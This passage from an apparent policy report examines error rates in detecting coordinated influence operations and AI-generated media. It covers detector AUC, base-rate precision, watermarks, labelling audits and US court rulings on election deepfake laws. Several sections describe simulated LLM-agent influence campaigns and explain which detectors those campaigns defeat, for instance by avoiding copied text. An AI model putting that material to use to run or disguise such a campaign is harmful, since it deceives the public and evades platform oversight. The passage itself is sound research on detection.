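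That method's AUC varies widely around the average from one operation to another. The table gives the AUC for each operation and the share of its accounts that were active enough for the software to score.

| Operation | AUC | Operation accounts that could be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 1.00 | 82% |
| Cuba | 0.97 | 85% |
| Ecuador | 0.93 | 29% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.88 | 77% |
| Iran 3 | 0.76 | 82% |
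| China 1 | 0.67 | 18% |
| Iran 4 | 0.63 | 9% |
| Iran 1 | 0.60 | 47% |
| Iran 6 | 0.34 | 71% |

For the last Iranian operation, the method did worse than guessing, usually ranking comparison accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUC of 0.66, but doing so would have ruined the result for Venezuela, and an investigator facing a new operation wouldn't know whether to reverse it. The investigator also couldn't simply choose the best of the eight methods, because none came first for every operation.

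The AUC covers only the accounts that the software could score, about 9,970 of the 152,000. It could not score half of the operation accounts because they had posted too little. In the fourth Iranian operation, a detector with a perfect AUC would still have missed 91% of the accounts.

Among the accounts that remained, almost half belonged to an operation. In the Emirati data the share was 86%, so flagging accounts at random would have been right 86% of the time. Precision measured on such data is a poor guide to precision on a real platform, where very few accounts belong to an operation.

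Iannucci and colleagues tested their own methods on all 26 operations and reported an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of guilty accounts that a detector finds. Their best combination, based on how soon accounts reposted the same post, had a median score of 0.62. A detector would get that score if 62% of the accounts it flagged were guilty and it found 62% of the guilty ones. The best of 20 earlier methods had a median of 0.39. However, the researchers gave their software the number of operation accounts to look for, which nobody would know in practice.

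The software typically found only a little over a third of an operation's accounts, even where the theory predicted that detection would be easy. Where the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible, the median F1 score was 0.04 or lower. The theory is therefore some guide to when a detector is likely to fail.

Accuracy also depends on which activity the software examines. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), which compares methods on the same 26 operations, notes that investigators often can't know in advance whether a new operation will rely on hashtags, links, replies or something else. It therefore combines several types of activity. Its version with four types was the most reliable on a weighted measure of precision and second-best overall. Iannucci and colleagues had less success when they pooled seven types,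 with a median precision between 4% and 22%, depending on what they counted as chance. The pooled data contained tight groups made up mostly of comparison accounts.

### Groups that only look like operations

In one set of tests, Iannucci and colleagues looked for those tight groups in 199 networks, each showing one type of activity in one operation. They found a cluster denser than chance in 190 networks, but only 112 of those clusters contained clearly more operation accounts than a random selection would have. An investigator who treated density as proof would often have accused the wrong people.

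Researchers have made a similar mistake about whole countries. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied how the operations' accounts interacted and reported that thirteen states' operations were deliberately working together. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) added ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. Without those users, Qatar's operation seemed linked to the joint operation of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and Russia, China and Iran seemed to act together.

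Pantè and colleagues compared the apparent links between states with the activity of ordinary users. They ran 197 tests on pairs of states, using replies, retweets, hashtags, links and wording, and none gave a statistically significant result. For retweets between the Qatari and the Egyptian and Emirati accounts, the p-value was 0.49, so a difference from ordinary users at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. These results do not prove that the states never cooperated, but they show that a map of suspicious connections is little evidence of coordination unless it is compared with the same map for people who are not under suspicion.

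Coordination detection can also confuse fans with political campaigners. In *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, Axelrod and Paolillo (2025) looked for political campaigns among 73,097 Twitter users who had retweeted heavily during the week of the vote. Their method singled out 2,275 accounts, and the largest group, 1,212 accounts, was promoting Korean pop bands, mainly BTS, for two music awards. Another 381 came from a left-leaning cluster, but many of them were campaigning for Taylor Swift. They urged people to "Vote Red", after one of her albums. Software that analyses only the words could mistake this for support for the Republicans.

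Axelrod and Paolillo chose their cut-off from the distribution of link strengths, in which a small cluster of very strong links stood apart from a large mass of weaker ones. The standard method, treating every statistically significant link as coordination, would have flagged almost all of their users.

Whether the fans count as false positives depends on the rule. Some of their posts set public targets for replies and retweets, so they were coordinating, and a coordination detector was right to flag them. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) cites online fandoms as an example of harmless coordination among human-run accounts. Under a rule against false identities, like Meta's, the fans would be violators only if their accounts were fake. The same is true of the campaign members in case D. A published error rate for coordination can therefore understate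 how often a platform would be wrong to act.

### AI-written campaigns on Telegram

Antonakaki and Ioannidis created their own campaigns, so they knew which channels belonged to each one and didn't have to rely on a platform's past removals. In October 2026 they reported the results of their project, TeleTwin, which used more than a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. The researchers added the campaigns' invented channels to this real data. Most campaigns had 10 channels, and an AI model wrote their posts. All the claims in these posts were fictional, and the researchers posted nothing to Telegram.

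The researchers generated 20 kinds of campaign three times each and scored five detectors on how well they separated the invented channels from the real ones. The table gives the range of AUC scores.

| What the detector compares | When the campaign's posts shared that feature | When they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Links | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Timing | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.54 |

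Each of these three detectors worked almost perfectly on the behaviour it was built for and was close to guessing on other behaviour. A fourth detector, which looked for overlapping words, did better on varied messages but was unreliable, scoring anywhere from 0.63 to 0.98.

The fifth detector compared the meaning of posts. It separated every busy campaign from the real channels with an AUC of 1.00, even during the first two weeks of the war between Israel and Iran, when the volume of real posts was highest. For the two quiet campaigns, its AUC was 0.94 and 0.87, but on average only one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign in the first case, and fewer than one in the second. The detector ranked the campaigns' channels above most of the real ones but below the few real channels that most resembled one another.

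Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set each detector to catch 80% of a campaign's channels and counted the innocent channels it flagged. The detector that compared meaning flagged at most 0.3% of innocent channels for busy campaigns, but 16.6% for the quietest one. There were close to 195 innocent channels, so it wrongly flagged about 32 to catch eight real ones. Four out of five flagged channels would have been innocent. A platform would probably do worse, because it would have to set the threshold without knowing which channels belonged to the campaign.

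The errors fell unevenly across political groups:

| Group of innocent channels | Share flagged in the search for the quietest campaign |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Some of these groups are small, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that the rates are indicative rather than precise. There were only eight Israeli channels, so one error would have raised that group's rate from 0% to 12.5%. The researchers also assigned the political labels themselves, based on channel descriptions and sample posts.

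The pattern does not show a fixed bias against one side. In the crisis period, the detector that compared words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think the channels at risk are those that relay the same news agencies or echo the same official line. If so, the political side flagged more often can change with the news and the choice of detector.

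These results come from invented campaigns on one service. The campaign channels were only two weeks old, whereas real operators may spend months building up an account. But real operators also make mistakes that the researchers did not imitate. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) looked for coordination at the start of the war in 2023 and found unsophisticated campaigns that depended on copied text and concentrated retweeting. Simple detectors therefore still catch some operations, but a search for copied text cannot show how many campaigns were careful enough to avoid copying.

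### When the crowd is also artificial

In the second part of TeleTwin, a simulated Telegram where AI agents also play the ordinary channels, every detector failed. The detector that compared meaning had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, and to catch 80% of a campaign it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 innocent channels.

The main reason was that the simulated channels sounded alike, because they all reacted to the same headlines through the same AI model. By the researchers' measure, a typical innocent channel was about 40 times more similar to its neighbours than a real one was to its own. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the earlier test, which diluted the evidence of coordination. If real users come to write most of their posts with a few AI models, detectors could face the same problem on real platforms. Nobody has measured how close platforms are to that point.

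When the campaign's channels appeared in ordinary channels' feeds, between 10 and 15 ordinary channels restated the campaign's story in their own words, and several of these were false positives. A successful campaign therefore causes false positives, because the people it persuades begin to resemble its members.

Other researchers also use simulations because they don't know which accounts belong to real campaigns. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial platform with up to 100,000 agents. It can provide perfect labels because it records which agents belong to the campaign, along with what every user sees. TeleTwin's failure suggests that the designers of such a platform would also have to check that the simulated public is as varied as a real one before trusting a detector's score on it.

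### AI agents that share a goal

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network of 50 AI agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users whose profiles came from real Twitter accounts. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In a second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held regular private discussions and voted on strategy.

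| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reposts that came from teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Density of ties within the campaign | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Not applicable |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Once the agents knew who shared their goal, they supported one another about as much as agents that planned together. Planning still somewhat affected which posts the agents repeated. An operator would not need to write a detailed plan for agents like these, so an investigator might never find one.

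The first column matters more for detection. Even agents that shared only a goal, and did not know who their teammates were, wrote very similar posts and reposted much of the same material. Their posts scored 0.89 for similarity, compared with 0.91 for agents that planned together. This similarity helps a platform find a swarm, but it also suggests that software would struggle to tell a swarm from strangers who each ask an AI model to help them support the same candidate.

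The comparison with ordinary agents probably exaggerates how much the campaign stood out. Half of the ordinary agents supported the campaign's politics and half opposed them, so they would have differed from one another more than ten agents with one goal, even if those ten had not coordinated. Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times and did not test a detector.

Detection can also fail by being too slow. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a debate about abortion among 200 agents with profiles based on Reddit users. The researchers added 80 agents that argued against the majority and later removed them. Removing them in round 10 of 50 left the minority view about one percentage point higher at the end than it would otherwise have been. Removing them in round 30 left it 5.5 points higher. Because the simulated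 users were also AI models, the figures are weak evidence about real opinions, but they illustrate why a platform might act before it is certain and accept more false positives.

He and colleagues also argue that a threshold set for one subject may fail for another. Their agents moved opinion much more on capitalism than on feminism. Error rates may also vary by subject, so a platform that had measured a rate of 0.3% on one political debate could not assume the same rate among football fans.

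### From error rates to wrongly flagged accounts

Precision depends on three numbers:

precision = (g × c) / (g × c + (1 − g) × f)

Suppose that 1,000 accounts in a million are coordinated and a detector catches 80% of them, or 800. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent accounts. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are coordinated, is 800 / 10,790, or about 7%.

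| False positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 16.6% | 165,834 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.3% | 2,997 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 89% |

The rates of 16.6% and 0.3% come from the Telegram experiment, which covered channels in a crisis. The table applies them to a million ordinary accounts only to show what such rates would mean at that scale. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the detector would need to flag no more than about one innocent account in 11,000.

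The calculation also explains why laboratory results can mislead. If half of the accounts were guilty, as in the data that Silva and colleagues scored, the detector with a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 99%. The same detector is less precise when innocent accounts make up a larger share of the total.

Small operations are even harder to detect. If the 40 personas in case B were the only coordinated accounts in the million, a detector that caught 32 of them at a false positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 3%. The platform could do much better by searching only the 2,000 accounts that commented on the tax. Even at a 1% false positive rate, it would flag about 20 innocent accounts along with the 32 personas, for a precision of 62%. However, people who care about the same tax tend to read the same articles and make the same complaints, so the false positive rate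 would probably rise as the search narrowed.

Detectors link accounts to one another, so they are also likely to flag innocent accounts in groups. A platform that mistakes a fan club for an operation might wrongly flag a thousand people in a single decision and almost nobody the next day. An average error rate does not show this variation. A reviewer who recognises the fan club can also correct all thousand errors at once.

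### What people and platforms can add

Few researchers propose letting software suspend accounts by itself. Antonakaki and Ioannidis caution against using any of the detectors they tested without human review. Review can improve precision a great deal. If reviewers in the example examined all 10,790 flagged accounts, confirmed 90% of the coordinated ones and wrongly confirmed 5% of the innocent ones, they would act against 720 coordinated accounts and about 500 innocent ones. Precision would rise from 7% to 59%. At five minutes per account, the review would take about 900 hours.

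These review rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on what the reviewers can see. Reviewers who read the same posts that the software compared may be misled by the same similarities, so a second check removes many errors only if it uses different evidence.

Platforms have such evidence in their log-in, device and payment records. Suppose device records supported the flags on 90% of the guilty accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. The same 10,790 flags would then lead to action against 720 guilty accounts and about 100 innocent ones, a precision of 88%. Precision would improve less among accounts with an innocent reason to share a device.

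The public tests of detectors described here used posts and other visible activity, so their error rates don't measure what a platform can achieve with its private records. Meta or X may well do much better than an AUC of 0.75, but outsiders have little means of checking. Silva and colleagues say data on operations is extremely difficult to obtain because most platforms lack transparency, and Olejnik and colleagues add that researchers may be unable to see how accounts on different platforms connect.

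Successful appeals can reveal some of the remaining mistakes. If a platform suspended 1,000 accounts for coordination and reinstated 50 of them because it had been wrong, the error rate would be at least 5%. The true rate could be much higher, because some innocent users never appeal and a reviewer may repeat the original mistake. The figure would also have to exclude suspensions for spam and other reasons, since the overall reversal rate could be low even if coordination detection were often wrong.

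A platform could get a better estimate, one that doesn't depend on who complained, by having a second team investigate a random sample of flagged accounts from scratch. To find out how many operations it missed, the platform would need to do the same with accounts that its software had cleared. That is far more expensive. If one account in a thousand is coordinated, the team would have to investigate about 5,000 cleared accounts to expect to find one that the detector missed.

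## How accurately content rules can be applied

A content rule can require a moderator to make up to three judgements: whether AI made the material, whether it is false or shows someone without their consent, and whether it does the harm the rule exists to prevent. Each judgement has its own error rate, and few rules need all three.

| Rule | Did AI make it? | Is it false, or without consent? | Is it harmful? |
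|---|---|---|---|
| Remove intimate images shared without consent | Not needed | Consent | The rule assumes it |
| Label realistic AI material | Needed | Whether it could pass as real | Not needed |
| Add Meta's "High Risk AI" label | Needed | Whether it misleads people | Needed |
| Remove misleading election clips | Not needed | Truth | Needed |
| Remove incitement to violence | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

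The picture in case A breaks a rule on intimate images whether it is a fake or a stolen photograph. The moderator has to know that the woman is real and did not consent, and a complaint from her can settle both. An election clip in which a candidate seems to admit to fraud is much harder to assess. The moderator has to find out what the candidate really said and judge whether voters are likely to believe the clip, perhaps a day before the vote. If each judgement is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be correct only 81% of the time.

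### How software recognises AI material

A detector is usually a program trained on many genuine and AI-made pictures that gives each new picture a score. The platform chooses a threshold and treats any picture that scores above it as AI-made. Many detectors rely on faint regular patterns in the pixels, which image generators leave when they build a full-sized picture from a smaller one.

Compression removes this fine detail, and social networks compress most of what people upload. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a combination of five detectors, three of which depend on such detail. The combination misclassified 106 of 2,000 images, labeling 66 genuine images as AI-made and 40 AI-made images as genuine. The misclassified images were considerably more compressed than the others.

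An AI tool can deliberately add an invisible watermark by making slight changes throughout a picture, and a matching decoder can later find the pattern. PPC Land reports a test of Google's SynthID watermark under 30 kinds of alteration, including cropping, noise and compression. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.72% of the watermarks. But a decoder can find only its own kind of watermark, so a negative result doesn't show that a camera took the picture.

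Signed provenance records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera, editing program or AI tool attaches a record of how it made or changed the file, including checksums, short codes calculated from the content, and adds a cryptographic signature. If someone later alters the content, the checksums no longer match, and if someone alters the record, the signature fails.

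*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), points out that a valid provenance record does not prove that the content is true. The record shows who signed the file and what they claimed about it, and the reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer. People can also remove the record. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. For example, someone could put a real photograph through an AI editor, change a few pixels and obtain a record showing that AI had altered it.

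The methods are stronger when combined. If a watermark points to a stored copy of the signed record, checking software can recover the record after someone has stripped it from the file. But The Decoder reports that only 20 of the 60 combinations the Microsoft researchers modelled gave high-confidence results under realistic attacks. Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, because people may rely too heavily on weaker ones.

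### Error rates on real-world material

When a file has no watermark or record, the platform has to rely on detectors, whose laboratory scores are a poor guide to how they will perform in use. For *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected videos from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, where captions, stickers and beauty filters often cover or change faces. They report that detectors with about 99% accuracy on a standard laboratory collection do far worse on newer and more realistic material, though the paper gives the lower figure as 68% in one place and about 80% in another.

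Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. The best of the nine commercial image tools was 93.5% accurate. But about 86% of the images were fake, and only four of the nine tools were more accurate than calling every image fake. The best of the three commercial video tools was 77% accurate, while calling every video fake would have been about 82% accurate.

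Detectors can also do harm by flagging genuine pictures as AI-made. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic news photographs connected with the Iran war through five commercial tools. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that the tools wrongly identified a photograph as AI-made in 10 of 75 verdicts, or 13%. One tool was wrong about six of the 15 photographs. The two tools that made no such mistake were the worst at recognising photographs that NewsGuard had altered with AI to change their meaning. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* also found that detectors were better at recognising real images than fake ones, so false alarms are not always the larger problem.

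Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, found a similar trade-off on 100 images they chose for their difficulty. The five commercial tools caught between 25% and 99% of the 79 fakes. The tool that caught nearly all of them also flagged three of the 21 genuine pictures, while the three that caught the fewest fakes flagged no genuine pictures.

Free research detectors did much worse on ordinary phone photographs. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve of them on real smartphone pictures, 9,115 for all but one slow detector. They set each threshold at the point where the detector made errors on real and fake images equally often in a separate test collection. When that collection contained older fakes, several detectors flagged 11% or fewer of the phone photographs as fake. When it contained modern fakes, the same detectors flagged 17% to 91%. The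 best AUC on modern AI images was 0.624, so no choice of threshold could have made these detectors reliable. Most of the phones were several years old, and the results may not hold for newer ones, which process pictures more heavily.

| Test | Genuine pictures | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blachez and colleagues, five commercial tools | 15 news photographs | 0% to 40% |
| Deshmukh and colleagues, five commercial tools | 21 portraits and everyday scenes | 0% to 14% |
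| von Stryk and Keuper, research detectors with modern thresholds | 9,115 phone photographs | 17% to 91% |

The tests of commercial tools used small samples. A tool that makes no mistakes on 15 photographs could still have a false positive rate of 15% or more.

Detectors' results differ partly because the tools differ in what they count as AI-made. NewsGuard also used AI to improve the lighting and blur the background of each news photograph without changing its meaning. The five tools flagged between 27% and 93% of these versions. During the war, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a genuine video of himself in a café to disprove rumours of his death. A filter or light edit appears to have blurred the background. Blachez and colleagues report that a detector gave the video a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and that social media users then circulated this result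 as evidence that he was dead.

Detectors do better on long passages. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. Two flagged none of the 495 human-written passages, and the third flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the AI text generated from a simple prompt. When the AI model imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of its text.

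These results are of little use in case B, where each persona writes a sentence or two about a tax. Short posts contain less text for a detector to analyze, and an operator can ask for 40 different styles. Text watermarks also work poorly on short passages, and paraphrasing can remove them. Even a detector that correctly identified AI-generated text would not distinguish the personas from the volunteers in case D.

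### How many AI posts carry a label

Platforms label AI material partly by reading watermarks and provenance records, so an auditor can test a platform by uploading files that AI tools have marked. Other auditors search for AI posts uploaded by ordinary users and count how many are labeled. The table includes two audits by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception.

| Audit | Sample | Share labelled |
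|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI images in top search results | TikTok about half, Instagram 23% of 13 posts |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 uploads to five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos posted on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% |
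| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes that users had posted | 33% |

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. The files should have been easy to label, since free checking tools could read marks in 15 of the 17.

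How well platforms label AI-generated content can change quickly or depend on which files are tested. In a March audit, Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 uploads, though many came from different tools. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in the same audit. But YouTube missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded in September.

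Ordinary users' posts are a harder test. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 by hand, 400 of which came from searches for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They identified 43 deepfakes among the 400, and 14 of the 43 (33%) had a label. With so few deepfakes, the true labelling rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 48%. The deepfakes in the whole sample of 500 had a median of 160,000 views, so unlabelled fakes were reaching many viewers.

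The rate may be lower partly because people remove marks before posting. Platforms remove them too. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own uploads, most of the original metadata was gone, although the watermarks from Google and OpenAI generally survived. If someone saves a deepfake from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may therefore be unable to recognise it as AI-generated.

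AI companies do not always give people a way to check whether content is AI-generated. In August 2026 Indicator looked for public detection tools from 13 companies whose products generate images, video or audio, and found none at seven of them. Of the other six companies' tools, only one identified all the test images from its own company's generator.

The audits provide much less evidence about labels on genuine posts. Five of the 500 posts had an AI label even though the researchers could not find clear signs of AI. The platforms may have mislabelled these posts, or the researchers may have failed to recognise the fakes. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let creators appeal a false label on their own work. YouTube has since begun to let creators remove labels that come from its new internal detector, but not those based on more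 reliable signals.

### Judging deception, truth and harm

People also disagree about what counts as a deepfake. Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote detailed instructions based on EU guidelines, practised on other posts, and then had two researchers judge each post separately. The pairs agreed on 79% to 98% of posts, depending on the question. On the main questions, they scored 0.59 to 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). A moderator with less time and a shorter rulebook would probably do worse.

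Truth is often harder to establish, because the evidence lies outside the post. At the start of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023, some people dismissed a picture of a charred body as an AI fake. Several experts thought it was probably real, but The New York Times reports that the doubts had already spread widely. A platform that had removed the picture as a fake would probably have suppressed real evidence of a death.

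Most falsehoods never receive a judgement. Indicator reported in September 2026 that crowdsourced fact-checking on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This figure measures coverage, so a system could be correct about every post it checks and still miss almost all false posts.

Wrong removals are a larger problem for rules that depend on harm. In January 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Kaplan was announcing looser rules, which gave Meta a reason to emphasise mistakes. His estimate also covers every kind of content rule, and the error rate for intimate images could be quite different from the rate for hate speech.

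Outsiders cannot work out the error rate for AI material. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could get a meaningful breakdown for synthetic media only from Instagram. About 9% of Instagram's reported decisions between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and nearly all of those removed the content or reduced its visibility. The breakdown does not show how many of the decisions were correct. Successful appeals would give a minimum number of errors, as they would for coordination decisions.

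Fast removal procedures create another kind of error, because people can send false requests. The longest experience with this comes from copyright law. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of copyright removal requests, mostly sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that did not match the work named in the request, and another 28% raised clear questions about their validity. Automated systems sent most of those requests, whereas a request about an intimate image has to come from the person shown or someone acting for her, so the rate of bad requests may be much lower. But platforms have a similar incentive to remove content before checking the request, and 48 hours leaves little time to check whether a person who says she is the woman in a picture is telling the truth.

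### Recognising copies of a known image

Once a moderator has decided that the picture in case A breaks the rules, software can look for copies without anyone repeating the judgement. Platforms can use a soft hash, a fingerprint calculated from the picture's general appearance, which changes only a little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. An ordinary checksum will find only identical files, because changing one pixel gives a completely different result.

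Suppose each fingerprint has 64 digits, all zeros or ones. A resized copy might differ from the original in three digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. If the platform counts up to eight differences as a match, and each digit of an unrelated picture is effectively random, the chance of a false match is:

[C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,8)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1 in 3.6 billion

Here C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose which k digits differ. The chance of a false match in one comparison is tiny, but the platform compares each upload with every picture on its list. With a million banned pictures, an innocent upload has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of matching one of them. At 100 million uploads a day, that is roughly 28,000 false matches daily. Allowing only four differences would reduce the number to about four a day, but the platform would miss more altered copies. Real pictures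 also resemble one another more than random digits do, so false matches would be more common than calculated here.

Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints cannot provide high-confidence authentication and are expensive to use at scale, but are valuable when a person investigates a serious case. To remove copies, a platform can have someone compare the matched pictures, which is much easier than deciding from scratch whether a picture is abusive. Matching does not catch new fakes. If the man in case A generates another picture of the same colleague in a different pose, its fingerprint will not match, and someone will have to report and judge that picture too.

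### Volume and the size of a mistake

Content rules apply to every post, so even a very accurate detector produces many errors. A platform that checks 100 million genuine pictures a day at a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag 100,000 of them. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 8,000 hours of work a day. Investigators of coordinated networks make far fewer decisions. Facebook uncovered just over 150 networks in more than four years, so its staff could have spent weeks on a single case.

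A platform can reduce the work by using detectors only on posts that users report or that are spreading quickly. This would have brought the Haifa video to a reviewer but might miss the picture in case A, which could do its harm by reaching a dozen colleagues before anyone reported it.

A wrong decision under a content rule usually removes or labels one post and leaves the account open. A wrong decision about coordination can close every account in the supposed network, which might be a fan club with more than a thousand members.

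Mistakes in applying content rules can also have effects beyond a single post. If a moderator wrongly adds a news photograph to a list of banned images, the software will remove every copy, including those in reports by other journalists. Under a repeat-offender rule, several wrong decisions can close an account. These mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they were, and 10% of decisions against posts were mistaken, the chance that three decisions against the same user were all wrong would be 1 in 1,000. But if a photographer's camera or editing software causes the detector to mislabel one real picture as fake, it may cause the same error with every picture, and the photographer could lose the account without having posted a fake.

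## Which kind of rule burdens free expression less

A photographer who loses an account because software mistook real pictures for AI-generated ones usually has no free speech claim against the platform. The First Amendment restricts American governments, and human rights treaties bind states. A company can therefore forbid lawful speech that a legislature could not.

### Governments and platforms

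In the United States, platforms also have speech rights. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to limit how large platforms could moderate users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them. The Florida case is still going on, and Masnick (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to rule for either side without a trial but again concluded that the First Amendment protects content moderation.

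Meta can therefore choose a coordination rule, a content rule or both, and American legislatures would struggle to forbid any of these choices. A company's ban can still be worse for a user than a legal penalty, since losing a Facebook account may cost them more of their audience than paying a small fine would. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not binding. Users depend largely on a company's promises, such as Meta's promise to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts.

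In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars government officials from coercing private companies into punishing speech for them. Coordination rules could make such pressure on platforms harder to spot, because an official who dislikes a campaign can send a platform a list of suspicious accounts without mentioning what the accounts posted.

### The American case for coordination rules

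The town of Gilbert, Arizona, allowed political signs to be much larger than signs that gave directions to an event such as a church service. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message, even if the lawmakers did not intend to censor anyone. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The government has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it.

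Targeting lies does not exempt a law from strict scrutiny. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law used to prosecute a man for falsely saying he had won the Medal of Honor. Governments can punish some false statements, including fraud and defamation, but these usually involve a specific injury to someone.

A law against posing as several people at once would apply whatever those people said. A court would probably ask only whether the law served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, which is an easier test to meet. The operator in case B could still attack the tax as often as he liked from one account, but he couldn't pretend to be several people.

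Legislators can easily lose this advantage by keeping a law narrow. For example, a court could decide that California's bot law depends on what the bot talks about, because the law covers only sales and votes. A law that covered false personas on every subject would avoid that objection but would also apply to a novelist who runs accounts for her characters.

### Rulings on election deepfakes

Several states have passed laws against AI-made fakes of election candidates, and most judges who have ruled on the free speech question have found against the state.

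| State law | What it does | Ruling | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Lets officials, and anyone who receives a deceptive election fake, sue over it | Unconstitutional, August 2025 | The state may not enforce it against the plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove fakes of candidates that users report | Struck down, August 2025 | On appeal, with the plaintiffs' brief filed in March 2026 |
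| Hawaii Act 191 | Makes it a crime to share election fakes recklessly | Unconstitutional, January 2026 | Permanent injunction |
| Montana SB 25 | Restricts negative AI-made campaign advertisements that lack a disclaimer | Probably unconstitutional, September 2026 | Preliminary injunction for the plaintiffs only |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Bans AI-made fakes meant to influence an election | No decision on free speech | In force while two lawsuits continue |

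The best-known case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California's governor denounced the video and soon afterwards signed the two laws.

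AB 2839 applied to realistic fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election, or to undermine confidence in the result. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as by content, because it did not cover flattering fakes. For example, a fake video of a candidate pushing a child into a river could have led to a lawsuit under the law, but one of her rescuing the child would have been legal.

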